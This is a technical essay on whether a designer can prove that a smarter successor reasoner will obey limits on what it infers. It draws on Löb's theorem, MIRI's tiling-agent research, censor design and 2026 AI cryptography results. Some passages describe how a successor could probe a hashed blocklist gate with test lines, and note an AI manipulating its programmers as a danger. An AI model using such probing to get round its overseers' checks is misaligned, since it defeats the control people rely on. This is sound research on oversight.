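# Trusting a smarter successor to honor limits on what it may infer

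## The designer's problem and the logic it rests on

A reasoner can build another that reasons better than it does. Programmers do this whenever they write a chess engine that beats them, and a machine might do it by rewriting its own code. The builder may want the new reasoner to respect an *inference restriction*, a rule about what it may conclude rather than what it may do in the world. How could the builder be confident, before switching the new reasoner on, that it will follow the rule? Hardly anyone has written about the question in exactly this form. An answer can draw on mathematical logic, above all a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, and on a small body of research on agents that design or modify agents.

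Suppose a mathematician has a slow program that searches for proofs in number theory. She wants to build a faster one that will work through the subject for her and write down whatever it proves, with the exception of one sentence, φ. This sentence states that a certain short program breaks a widely used cipher, at every key length, in a modest number of steps. (Statements about programs translate into statements about numbers, so φ is a sentence of arithmetic.) She can write φ down but does not know whether it has a proof, and she would rather nobody found one, because a proof would assure every reader that the attack works. She is the *designer*, the new program is the *successor*, and φ is the *forbidden result*.

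### Two senses of "smarter"

The successor could outdo its designer by searching better from the same axioms, with faster hardware or better judgment about which lemma to try next. Or it could start from stronger axioms, and so reach conclusions that she could not reach from hers, however long she searched.

A *theory* is a set of axioms with rules of proof. It *proves* a sentence when a proof from its axioms exists, even if no one has found it. The designer's theory is T and the successor's is S. If the successor is only better at searching, S and T are the same theory, and the successor finds proofs sooner. If the successor has stronger axioms, S proves everything that T proves and some things that T does not.

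If φ has no proof in T, a successor that reasons correctly from T's axioms will never derive it, however fast it runs. If φ does have a proof in T, a successor with better search can find it sooner, and a program that tries every possible proof in order of length is certain to find it eventually unless something stops it. With the stronger axioms of S, a sentence that has no proof in T may have a two-line proof. These points follow from the definitions, but a designer who says only that her successor is "smarter" has not specified which case applies.

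### Provability inside arithmetic

A theory is formal if a machine can check its proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that an algorithm must be able to decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction means that if a property holds of zero and passes from each number to the next, it holds of every number. The set theory ZFC is much stronger than PA and suffices for all ordinary mathematics.

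A machine can check proofs mechanically, so it can list the theorems of PA by running through all finite strings of symbols and recording what each valid proof proves. But no machine can decide, for every sentence, whether it will appear on the list. The search eventually finds any sentence that is a theorem, but it never ends for one that isn't. Some weaker theories do have decision procedures, including Euclidean geometry and arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. A designer could use such a procedure to decide whether φ is a theorem if her successor reasoned only within one of these theories, but a successor that does number theory needs multiplication.

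Kurt Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number so that arithmetic could be used to describe proofs. Since proofs can be checked mechanically, an arithmetical formula can express the relation "x codes a proof in T of the sentence with code y", and T proves each true instance of that formula and refutes each false one. The *provability predicate*, □φ, is the formula for "some number codes a proof of φ". It contains φ's code number rather than φ, so □φ and φ are different sentences, and T may prove one without the other. A subscript on □ specifies the system when necessary, as in □ₛφ for a proof in S. The *consistency statement* Con(T) is ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1.

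The provability predicate obeys three rules, which David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first set out in a more awkward form in 1939 and Löb later streamlined:

1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. T proves □A → □□A.

The first holds because an actual proof has a specific code number, which T can verify. The second holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B. The third requires carrying out the argument for the first inside T. For PA, this takes about a dozen tedious pages, according to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*.

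The *diagonal lemma* is also necessary. It states that for any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ F(code of D). The lemma provides only this provable equivalence, though logicians often describe D as a sentence about itself.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent theory T with a modest amount of arithmetic proves its own consistency. The proof starts from a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. Reasoning in T, suppose □G. Rule 3 gives □□G, and the equivalence gives □¬□G. Together these give □⊥. Hence T proves Con(T) → ¬□G. If T proved Con(T), it would then prove ¬□G, therefore G by the equivalence, and therefore □G by rule 1, so T would be inconsistent.

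For a designer, Gödel's theorem matters because it limits what one theory can prove about another. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be worthless as evidence, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including that one. But let S contain all of T, and suppose T proves Con(S). Then S proves Con(S) as well, and by Gödel's theorem S is inconsistent. A contradiction in S is a finite object that T can verify, so T also proves that S is inconsistent, which makes T inconsistent too. A consistent designer therefore cannot prove the consistency of any successor whose axioms include her own. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses the same reasoning against Hilbert's hope of proving ZFC consistent within a weaker, safer theory.

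The theorem concerns only what can be derived in one formal system, so people may still have excellent reasons, from outside T, to think T consistent. Someone who believes that T's axioms are true can add Con(T) as a new axiom. The enlarged theory is stronger than T and is sound if T was, but it still does not prove its own consistency, so the step can be repeated through infinitely many stages. This is the cleanest example of a successor with stronger axioms, since the successor's theory is T plus the designer's belief that T is consistent.

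A designer who accepts a proof of consistency should also check how the consistency statement defines provability. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant provability predicate that counts a proof of A only if no proof of ¬A has a smaller code number. For a consistent theory, it picks out exactly the same theorems as the ordinary predicate. Yet T can prove its own "consistency" when the statement uses Rosser's predicate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

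### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent, in PA, to its own provability (H ↔ □H). Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, has no proof. Three years later Löb showed more generally that, for any sentence A, if a theory T such as PA proves □A → A, then T proves A. Henkin's sentence is therefore provable, since H ↔ □H includes □H → H.

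According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, PA proves a sentence of the form "if A is provable, then A" only in the trivial case where it already proves A. This is surprising because everything PA proves is true of the numbers.

Löb's proof resembles a bad argument for the existence of Santa Claus. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose C is true. Then what it states holds, and since its condition is met, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if C is true, Santa Claus exists, which is C itself. So C is true, and Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic cannot define truth, so this argument cannot be carried out there unchanged. Löb used provability instead. The step from "A is provable" to A is not automatic, as it was with truth, so the proof needs the assumption □A → A.

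The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → A). Every line below is a theorem of T, given the assumption.

| Line | T proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → A) | The diagonal lemma supplies such an L. |
| 2 | L → (□L → A) | This is one half of line 1. |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → A)) | Line 2 has a proof, so by rule 1 T proves that it has one. |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → A) | By rule 2, a proof of L would combine with line 2 into a proof of □L → A. |
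| 5 | □L → (□□L → □A) | Rule 2 again: add a proof of □L, and a proof of A results. |
| 6 | □L → □□L | Rule 3: if L has a proof, then □L has one. |
| 7 | □L → □A | Lines 5 and 6 together: if L has a proof, so does A. |
| 8 | □A → A | This is the assumption. |
| 9 | □L → A | Lines 7 and 8 together: if L has a proof, then A holds. |
| 10 | L | Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so the left-hand side follows. |
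| 11 | □L | Line 10 has a proof, so rule 1 applies. |
| 12 | A | Lines 9 and 11 together. |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every sentence A, true or false, and are harmless. The problem comes from line 8, which converts "A has a proof" into "A". The rest follows from how L was chosen.

Gödel's second theorem is the case where A is ⊥. Con(T) is ¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so a theory that proved its own consistency would prove ⊥. Logicians call the sentences □A → A, one for each A, the *soundness schema*. A consistent theory proves an instance of the schema only if it also proves that instance's A.

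Now let A be the forbidden result, φ. This is a direct application of the theorem, not a result from the literature. Suppose the successor shares the designer's axioms, and she wants to prove that if it ever proved φ, then φ would be true. In symbols, this is □φ → φ. If T does not prove φ, she cannot prove □φ → φ either. If she does prove it, the twelve lines above turn her proof into a proof of φ. By vouching for her successor about φ, she would have derived the forbidden result without trying to.

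In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, describe the general difficulty. A designer would like to reason that the successor thinks much as she does, that her own thinking is sound, and that the successor's is therefore sound too. They point out that this reasoning leads to inconsistency in a formal setting. A consistent theory cannot assert that its own proofs, or those of an equally strong successor, are always right. This limitation is called the *Löbian obstacle*, and it is most serious when successors build successors of their own.

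### Reasoning about a successor one cannot predict

The second difficulty, which is unrelated to self-reference, is reasoning about a cognitive system, possibly one very like oneself, whose exact outputs one cannot predict. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) introduces this subject with the example of IBM's chess machine Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves against the world champion Garry Kasparov. If they could have, they could have played at its level themselves. But they knew how the program searched the tree of possible continuations, so they had good grounds to believe that its moves would be aimed at winning.

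The name honours Vernor Vinge, who stressed in 1993 that people struggle to predict minds smarter than their own. Soares and Fallenstein explain that the simplest way to evaluate a plan involving another agent is to work out what that agent would do in each situation and reason backwards. But a designer who could do this for her successor in every case would already know all its choices, so the successor would not be smarter than she is. They contrast a military drone, which existing verification methods might show to obey its rules of engagement, with an artificial general that must run a whole war and will devise strategies nobody listed.

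The sense in which the mathematician cannot predict her successor depends on how it is smarter. If it shares her axioms, she could in principle prove every one of its theorems herself, and lacks only the time. If its axioms are stronger, some of its theorems have no proof in T. She could still learn what it will write by following its program step by step, but she doesn't have the time for that either.

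The designer must therefore refer to the successor's outputs only in general terms. In Yudkowsky's more technical phrasing, the successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers, the "for every" and "there is" of logic. She may argue that for every sentence x, if the successor writes x, then x is not φ, but she must derive this from how the program works, not by predicting that it will write one lemma on Monday and another on Tuesday and checking that neither is φ.

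The designer's problem is harder than the Deep Blue example suggests, because a single appearance of the sentence φ would refute the designer's claim about it. Deep Blue's programmers could still reasonably believe that their machine was playing to win after it lost the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov, since a belief about what a search aims at can survive some failures.

The same rule applies to a reasoner that modifies itself, or that only considers thinking for another minute. Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think further. The player cannot know what the extra thoughts will be, but would hardly bother if they were likely to be directed at losing. So the successor may be the designer itself a little later, rather than a separate machine.

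Research on this problem has concentrated on properties that *tile*, meaning that each agent with the property builds or becomes only agents that also have it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff opened the field in 2013 with *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which studied how an agent could approve a successor that reasons much as it does. Two years later, Fallenstein and Soares reviewed the work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors in *Vingean Reflection*.

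In the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares say that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they defend formal proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. In their view, the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, does not account for the fact that a designer cannot compute her successor's choices. They add that engineers already use formal logic where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that many of the Gödelian obstacles reappear in early attempts at probabilistic logic. This is a fair defence of starting with formal proof, though it does not show that every later method must meet the same obstacles. Some work still takes the proof-based approach. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that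 a system which modifies itself should have to attach a proof to each modification.

The mathematician has to prove that her successor will never write φ. She cannot do this by running the search in advance and reading each conclusion, because the search has no end, and the next conclusion could be φ even if the first million were not. If φ does turn up and the two theories are the same, she has just derived the forbidden result from her own axioms. When S is stronger, T may still not prove φ. For instance, if S is T with Con(T) added and φ is Con(T), all she can then prove in T is □ₛφ, that S proves φ. But she now has the complete proof in S, and only her refusal to accept S's axioms keeps her from concluding φ. Checking the successor's conclusions one by one therefore requires her to do the work that she built the restriction to prevent.

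## Stating what the successor must not derive

So far, the mathematician has said only that the successor must never derive one sentence, φ. She cannot build from that because she has not decided whether close variants of φ are also forbidden, or how close to φ the successor may come without writing it. Each answer would require a different check.

### Kinds of restriction

A ban on a single sentence φ, which says that a particular program breaks a cipher, is the easiest to state and to check, because a machine only has to compare two strings. But the ban doesn't apply if the successor finds that a slightly different program breaks the same cipher. A broader ban could cover every sentence of the form "program e breaks the cipher within so many steps", for any program e. A machine can recognise that form as easily as it recognises φ. The broader ban still omits the sentence that *some* program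 breaks the cipher, which the successor might be able to prove without identifying the program.

The designer could instead let the successor write whatever it proves, but give it fewer axioms. If every proof of φ in T uses a certain axiom α, a successor without α will never prove φ, and nobody has to monitor it. But the successor can still take α as a hypothesis. By the deduction theorem, if T proves φ with the help of α, the weakened theory proves α → φ. Anyone who believes α, as the designer does, can then infer φ. Removing α also stops the successor from proving any other theorem that depends on it.

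Weaker rules may not help at all. Heyting arithmetic has the axioms of Peano arithmetic but drops the law of excluded middle, which says that every sentence is either true or false. Work by Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen in 1933 implies that Heyting arithmetic still proves every theorem of Peano arithmetic of the form "for every n, a certain finite computation gives a certain result". φ has this form because there are finitely many keys of each length and φ limits the number of steps, so if Peano arithmetic proves φ, Heyting arithmetic does too.

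A cap on effort, such as a limit of N symbols per proof, applies to every subject equally. It blocks φ only if φ has no proof within the limit, and it blocks every other theorem for which that is true. If the successor may save results and reuse them in later proofs, it can split a long proof into many short ones, so the cap has to apply to their combined length. A cap on running time is even harder to set. The designer knows how long her old program took to cover a given range of proofs, but she can't predict how much faster the successor will be.

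She could also forbid a whole subject. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, describes an AI that may not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models permits, though it could still become extremely good with material objects and technology. The restriction is meant to avoid the many dangers that begin with a good model of a mind. For example, the AI might manipulate its programmers, or simulate a person in such detail that the simulation could suffer. One of two proposed designs can rewrite itself, but it detects when a problem is turning into one about minds and hands it to the approved models. The other uses a known algorithm and does not improve itself, and its builders shape it to have little ability to model minds.

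The first design needs a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modeling a human, which Arbital's definition extends to modeling anything that humans partly affect, such as prices, traffic and the wording of a repair manual. The test would have to cover every hypothesis the AI might consider, resist loopholes, and still allow enough harmless computation for the AI to work. Human monitors approving subjects one at a time would fall behind an AI that proposed a new one every second.

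A commenter on the page thinks people would hardly accept such a large loss of ability for safety. The commenter adds that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people has something deeply wrong with it, which will probably cause harm in some other way. This second objection is a good one against the genie, whose designers fear what the AI might do with its knowledge. It is weaker in the cipher case, because a proof of φ would be dangerous whoever had it.

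### What counts as deriving

The simplest definition is that the successor derives φ when it writes φ as a line of a proof. This either happens or it doesn't, so a gate (a fixed check on every line before it reaches memory) could detect it.

A successor might never write the forbidden sentence φ and still be nearly sure of it. If it gives φ a probability of 0.99 without proving it, and plans accordingly, it has concluded φ for most practical purposes. The designer could set a ceiling of, say, 0.95 on the probability of φ, but this also limits the probabilities the successor can give other sentences. If it gives both ψ and ψ → φ a probability of 0.99, φ must have a probability of at least 0.98, because the chance that either is false is at most 0.02. To stay under the ceiling and remain coherent, the successor has to lower its confidence in ψ or in ψ → φ, even if it has excellent evidence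 for both.

The successor could also store both ψ and ψ → φ in memory without writing φ, which any reader could then derive. Sometimes only the implication is known, and the hard part is establishing the premise. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) provides an example in HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Earlier work had proved that finding a certain symmetry would permit an attack. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its researchers, using the model Claude Mythos Preview, had found an attack that significantly weakens the scheme. A ban on the sentence "HAWK is weak" would not have covered the earlier theorem, although it was half of the argument.

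She can require that the successor not hold any set of sentences from which φ can be proved in fewer than, say, a thousand symbols. A machine could check this in principle by trying every shorter string, though the number of strings is astronomical. She cannot simply forbid the successor to hold premises from which φ follows, because if φ is a theorem of T, the axioms of T are such premises, and a successor that shares them would break the rule from the start.

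### Why "in any wording" has no mechanical test

The successor could get around a ban on φ by putting a double negation in front of it or swapping the two sides of an equation inside it. The designer would like to bar φ in any wording, which to a logician would mean barring every sentence that T proves equivalent to φ. No machine can apply this broader ban. This follows in a few steps from the undecidability of arithmetic, but it is not a published result about successors.

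Suppose a program E could take any sentence ψ and determine correctly, in a finite time, whether T proves ψ ↔ φ. Pick any sentence χ and give E the sentence χ ↔ φ. E then determines whether T proves

(χ ↔ φ) ↔ φ.

The sentence (χ ↔ φ) ↔ φ is equivalent to χ. If φ is true, neither comparison with φ changes the truth value of χ. If φ is false, the first comparison reverses it and the second reverses it back. Propositional logic alone establishes this equivalence, so T proves (χ ↔ φ) ↔ φ exactly when T proves χ. E would therefore decide, for every χ, whether χ is a theorem of T. No machine can do that for a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic, so E cannot exist.

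Listing the theorems of T would eventually identify every paraphrase of a forbidden sentence, but it would never confirm that some harmless sentences are not paraphrases. A successor that needed this confirmation before writing each line could therefore wait forever to write a harmless one.

Even with a perfect test, the ban is useful only when the successor's axioms are stronger than T. If T proves φ, it also proves φ equivalent to every other theorem of T, including 2 + 2 = 4, so the ban blocks everything the successor could correctly conclude. If T does not prove φ, it proves none of the banned sentences, so a successor that shares T would never have derived one. But suppose the successor's theory S is T with Con(T) added, and φ is Con(T). The ban should then also cover Gödel's sentence G, which T proves equivalent to Con(T) even though the two look nothing alike.

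She might settle for barring sentences that are equivalent to φ by pure logic, without the axioms of arithmetic. The same argument rules this out, since a test for logical equivalence would decide which sentences are logically valid, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no machine can do this. A machine can check truth tables, but they catch ¬¬φ and miss a version of φ with n + 1 rewritten as 1 + n. A search for short proofs of equivalence catches more, but misses every paraphrase whose equivalence takes longer to prove. She could instead use a broader rule and bar every sentence that mentions the attacking program. This would block the harmless observation that the program has forty instructions, and would still miss sentences about a second program that behaves identically. Any list that a machine can check will miss some paraphrases, block some harmless sentences, or do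 both.

### Barring a conclusion or giving up a premise

Different restrictions limit the successor in different ways. For example, if it starts from the premises p, p → q and q → r but may not derive r, it could either write everything except r or give up one of the premises.

We can compare the losses by counting the conclusions available in each case, treating two sentences as the same if they agree under every assignment of true and false to p, q and r. There are eight assignments, and a sentence is fixed by which of them make it true, so there are 2⁸ = 256 different sentences. The premises together force p, q and r all to be true, so a sentence follows from them if it is true under that one assignment. Half of the sentences are true under it, so the successor begins with 128 conclusions.

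Barring r alone removes one of these but leaves p ∧ r available, so the designer should also bar everything that entails r, which removes eight in all.

| Restriction | Conclusions left, of 128 | Does r still follow from what is left? |
|---|---|---|
| Bar r and every sentence that entails it | 120 | Yes, from q and q → r |
| Give up q → r | 64 | No |
| Give up p → q | 32 | No |
| Give up p | 16 | No |

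The least restrictive rule still lets the successor derive r in one step. The other rules prevent it from deriving r, but each rules out at least half of what it could otherwise conclude.

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson called this second kind of change *contraction* in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), now the standard account of belief revision. They assume that a reasoner's beliefs include everything that follows from them. To contract by r, the reasoner moves to a smaller set of beliefs that still includes everything that follows from it but does not include r, giving up no more than necessary. The reasoner takes the largest subsets of the old beliefs that do not imply r, selects the best of them, and keeps only the beliefs that all the selected subsets share.

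The example has four such largest subsets, each with 64 conclusions. Giving up q → r produces one of them. Giving up p as a premise discards more than necessary, because it also removes harmless consequences of p such as r → p. A careful contraction would keep those and also end with 64 conclusions. If the reasoner has no grounds for preferring any subset and keeps only what all four share, it is left with eight conclusions. Logic does not supply the preference, so somebody has to decide which belief matters least.

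This theory has no way to bar r alone, because a belief set that contains p, p → q and q → r also contains r, whether or not anyone has written it down. If the danger comes from a written proof that others can copy, a ban on writing it is easy to impose and may be enough. If the danger is that anyone could work out r from what the successor has published, the designer needs contraction.

In arithmetic, she may be unable to carry out contraction. She doesn't know whether the old beliefs T imply the forbidden sentence φ, and the first step is to determine that and which subsets of T imply φ. If T does not prove φ, contraction leaves T unchanged. If it does, she has to find out which axioms to weaken, and the most direct way is to look at a proof of φ.

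### When a refusal gives the secret away

Database researchers have worked on a closely related problem since 1983 under the name *controlled query evaluation*. In *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (Cuenca Grau and Kharlamov, 2015), a *policy* lists the sensitive information, and a *censor* checks whether answering a query could violate the policy and, if so, distorts the answer. An optimal censor answers as much as it can without violating the policy.

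Suppose the secret is that Ann is ill, and the censor refuses to answer only when the true answer would disclose it. Someone asks whether Ann is ill. If she is well, the censor answers no. If she is ill, it refuses, and the questioner can infer from the refusal that she is ill. To prevent this, the censor must refuse the question whether or not Ann is ill. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) uses a general criterion of this kind, requiring that the answers from a database with secrets be the same as those from some database without them, so that nobody can tell which one they are querying.

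Suppose the successor publishes its theorems in order of discovery and prints "withheld" whenever it blocks one. If φ is the only sentence on its list, the first such notice means that S proves φ. A reader who trusts the successor's axioms will conclude φ without seeing a proof. Adding ¬φ to the list makes the notice less informative, but a reader can still tell that S proves one of the two. Announcing from the start that it will not work on the question would be safer, but then the successor could never report the welcome result that the program fails to break the cipher.

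Saying nothing about blocked lines passes the database test only if the published theorems could equally have come from a reasoner that never found φ. A list that includes q and q → r but omits r fails. *Confidentiality-Preserving Data Publishing for Credulous Users by Extended Abduction* (2011) requires that no secret follow from the published material combined with the reader's prior knowledge. The successor's readers are mathematicians with libraries, so a lemma that looks harmless to the designer may be all that one of them still needs to derive a secret.

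A database censor may also lie, but this is a poor option for a reasoner that builds on its own records. If φ is a theorem of S and the successor records ¬φ to hide φ, its records contradict its axioms, and it can then derive anything, including φ.

As with the premises, there is a choice among censors that are each optimal but withhold different things. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* avoids an arbitrary choice by also considering a censor that releases only what every optimal censor would release. The paper proves that this cautious censor meets the indistinguishability criterion for a broad class of yes-or-no queries. In the example of p, q and r, the same caution leaves eight of 128 conclusions.

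### A list that does not disclose its contents

The text of φ contains the attacking program. Anyone who opens the successor's code and reads its list of forbidden results can copy the program and try it, even without a proof. The successor can read the list too. The designer therefore needs a list that a machine can check results against but nobody can read.

The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Computing the hash is quick, but the only practical way to recover the text from it is to guess texts and hash each guess. The designer could store only the hash of φ, and the gate would hash each new line and compare the result with the stored hash.

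SecureDNA, a nonprofit that screens orders for synthetic DNA, uses a more elaborate version. Companies that make DNA need to recognise sequences from dangerous pathogens, but a public list of those sequences would help anyone who wanted to build one. The system cuts each order into short overlapping stretches, hashes them with a secret key, and compares the results with a database of hashed hazards. Several servers hold parts of the key, so none of them can compute the hashes alone. Since changing one letter changes the whole hash, the database also includes many altered sequences, listed in advance, that would probably still function. Its curators remove stretches that occur in harmless organisms. They face the same trade-off as the designer, between missing variants of what is forbidden and blocking harmless material.

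The secret key matters because a plain hash protects only what nobody can guess. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that in November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, whom Anthropic had briefed on an unpublished cryptography paper, posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known the title without revealing it in the meantime. Michael DeBono recovered the title with the AI models Gemini and Fable, basically by guessing every plausible title. Aaronson remarks that cryptographers could tell from the title what the result was.

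A successor that is smarter than its designer will be good at such guessing. If the hashes depend on a secret key, the successor cannot compute them itself, but the gate computes one for every line the successor submits. The designer might therefore accept only lines that come with a proof, so that bare guesses get no response. But if the gate hashes only whole lines, a forbidden φ can still pass as φ ∧ (0 = 0). If it also hashes the parts of each line, as SecureDNA does with an order, the successor can test any guess ψ by submitting ψ → ψ, which always has a proof, and seeing whether the gate stops it. Shutting the successor down after a set number of refusals would slow this down. So would adding many decoys to the list, though that would also block more harmless sentences.

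### Attacks and security proofs in the cryptography of 2026

This assumes that the designer can at least say which results are dangerous. Often the same theorem is both an attack on a cipher and a proof of security, even though the cipher makes a convenient example because the two seem easy to tell apart.

Much of cryptographic theory consists of *reductions*, methods for turning any solution of a problem A into a solution of a problem B. A cryptographer can use a reduction as evidence that A is secure, because if B is hard, A must be hard too. An attacker can use the same reduction as half of an attack on B, the other half being a solution of A. Let ψ state that A is easy and φ that B is easy. The reduction proves ψ → φ, and the security proof is its contrapositive, ¬φ → ¬ψ. The two are logically equivalent, so no restriction on content could allow one and block the other.

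Which use matters depends on later discoveries. In the mailing-list discussion *S-unit attacks*, a contributor considered a claimed attack on a lattice problem that underlies several cryptosystems (a lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions). The contributor observed that the attack would leave the reductions from that problem valid but mostly useless as evidence of security, since a system at least as hard to break as an easy problem may itself be easy to break.

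On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that the papers show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. One paper contains a new quantum attack on structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. The other three strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), says that the results lower the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices and raise its confidence in unstructured ones. A designer who had barred the model from deriving "attacks on lattice cryptography" would have had to decide how to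 treat research that produced both an attack on structured lattices and support for unstructured ones.

The attack currently poses no practical danger. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of independent cryptographers, puts its running time at about n^(log n) for the simplest case, where n measures the size of each structured component. This grows much more slowly than an exponential, so the attack is faster than exponential-time attacks when n is enormous. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the standard systems use values of n between 256 and 1024, which are far too small for it to help. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the two US standards it affects in theory would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The panel also expects the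 attack to improve, so a restriction that covered only practical attacks would have allowed a result that might lead to a practical one.

The failed attacks were also valuable. Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that attempts to break cryptography with the best AI models deserve encouragement, because nothing else would make people trust it more (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). A successor forbidden to look for attacks cannot provide this evidence, since its failure to find one would show only that it had obeyed.

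The laboratories have accepted that argument and imposed restrictions anyway. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice papers, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They defended such testing by saying that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They also restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and said they were increasing safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Restricting access controls who learns a result after a model has derived it. The safeguards are closer to a limit on inference, and they define what is forbidden by its purpose, although the companies' own testing needs models that can find attacks.

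Their statement also shows how hard it is to withhold a result without giving clues to it. It doesn't name the weaknesses, but says that they do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and that these rest on different mathematics. It also urges a faster move to those standards. A reader can infer that the weaknesses lie in the older systems the standards are meant to replace. CIRG has asked laboratories to go further and report what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they spent on each. A laboratory that did so for every system except one would reveal which one to examine for weaknesses.

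## Trying to prove that the successor's theory does not yield the forbidden result

The narrowest restriction bans a single sentence φ. The mathematician's most direct assurance would be a proof, from her own axioms T, that the successor's theory S does not prove φ (in symbols, T ⊢ ¬□ₛφ). She could then let the successor search without limits, since there would be no proof of φ to find. But if S includes all of T, then T can prove this only if T is inconsistent, whatever φ is about.

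### Why unprovability implies consistency

If S were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence. So anyone who shows that S fails to prove even one sentence has shown that S is consistent.

1. Suppose T proves ¬□ₛφ.
2. S proves ⊥ → φ by logic alone. T can verify this short proof, so T proves □ₛ(⊥ → φ).
3. A proof of ⊥ in S would combine with that proof into a proof of φ. T can show this, so T proves □ₛ⊥ → □ₛφ.
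4. Turning the implication round, T proves ¬□ₛφ → ¬□ₛ⊥.
5. By steps 1 and 4, T proves ¬□ₛ⊥, which is Con(S).
6. S includes T, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent designer cannot prove the consistency of such a successor. So T is inconsistent.

None of the steps depends on what φ states. *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable* (Boolos, 1994) gives the version with a single theory, "the whole of math". Mathematics proves that two plus two is not five, but unless it is inconsistent, it does not prove that "two plus two is five" has no proof. The version with a designer and a successor follows from the same facts by a short derivation.

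S does not prove φ exactly when S + ¬φ is consistent, so the claim that S does not prove φ is at least as strong as Con(S). If S refutes φ, the claim is equivalent to Con(S).

The same gap appears in research on programs that search for proofs before they act. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that read each other's code before playing a game in which each player gains by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate. One program, DefectBot, always defects. PA proves this, but it does not prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that takes PA+1, which is PA with Con(PA) added. Another program, FairBot, cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot defects against DefectBot, but proving this also takes PA+1. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust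 Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) explains that if PA were inconsistent, programs of this kind would find the proof they search for against every opponent, and so would always cooperate.

This affects the design of a third program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it and defect against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues let it use PA+1 to check the second condition, because with PA alone it could not cooperate with a copy of itself.

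### A successor with weaker axioms

Step 6 of the argument requires S to include T. If the successor has weaker axioms, the designer may be able to certify it outright. For example, ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) can certify PA. ZF proves that the set of natural numbers exists, that the axioms of PA are true of those numbers, and that the rules of proof preserve truth. PA therefore proves nothing false. If ZF also refutes φ, then PA does not prove φ.

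Certification is sometimes possible even when φ is true. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a statement about colourings of finite sets that is provable in set theory and implies, by reasoning available in PA, that PA is consistent. If PA proved the statement, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. A designer working in ZF could keep this theorem from her successor by giving it only the axioms of PA.

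The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* describes a long series of theories in which stronger theories prove weaker ones consistent. Second-order arithmetic, which adds sets of natural numbers, proves PA consistent, and third-order arithmetic proves second-order arithmetic consistent. ZFC with an added axiom that a "strongly inaccessible cardinal" (a kind of very large infinity) exists proves ZFC consistent.

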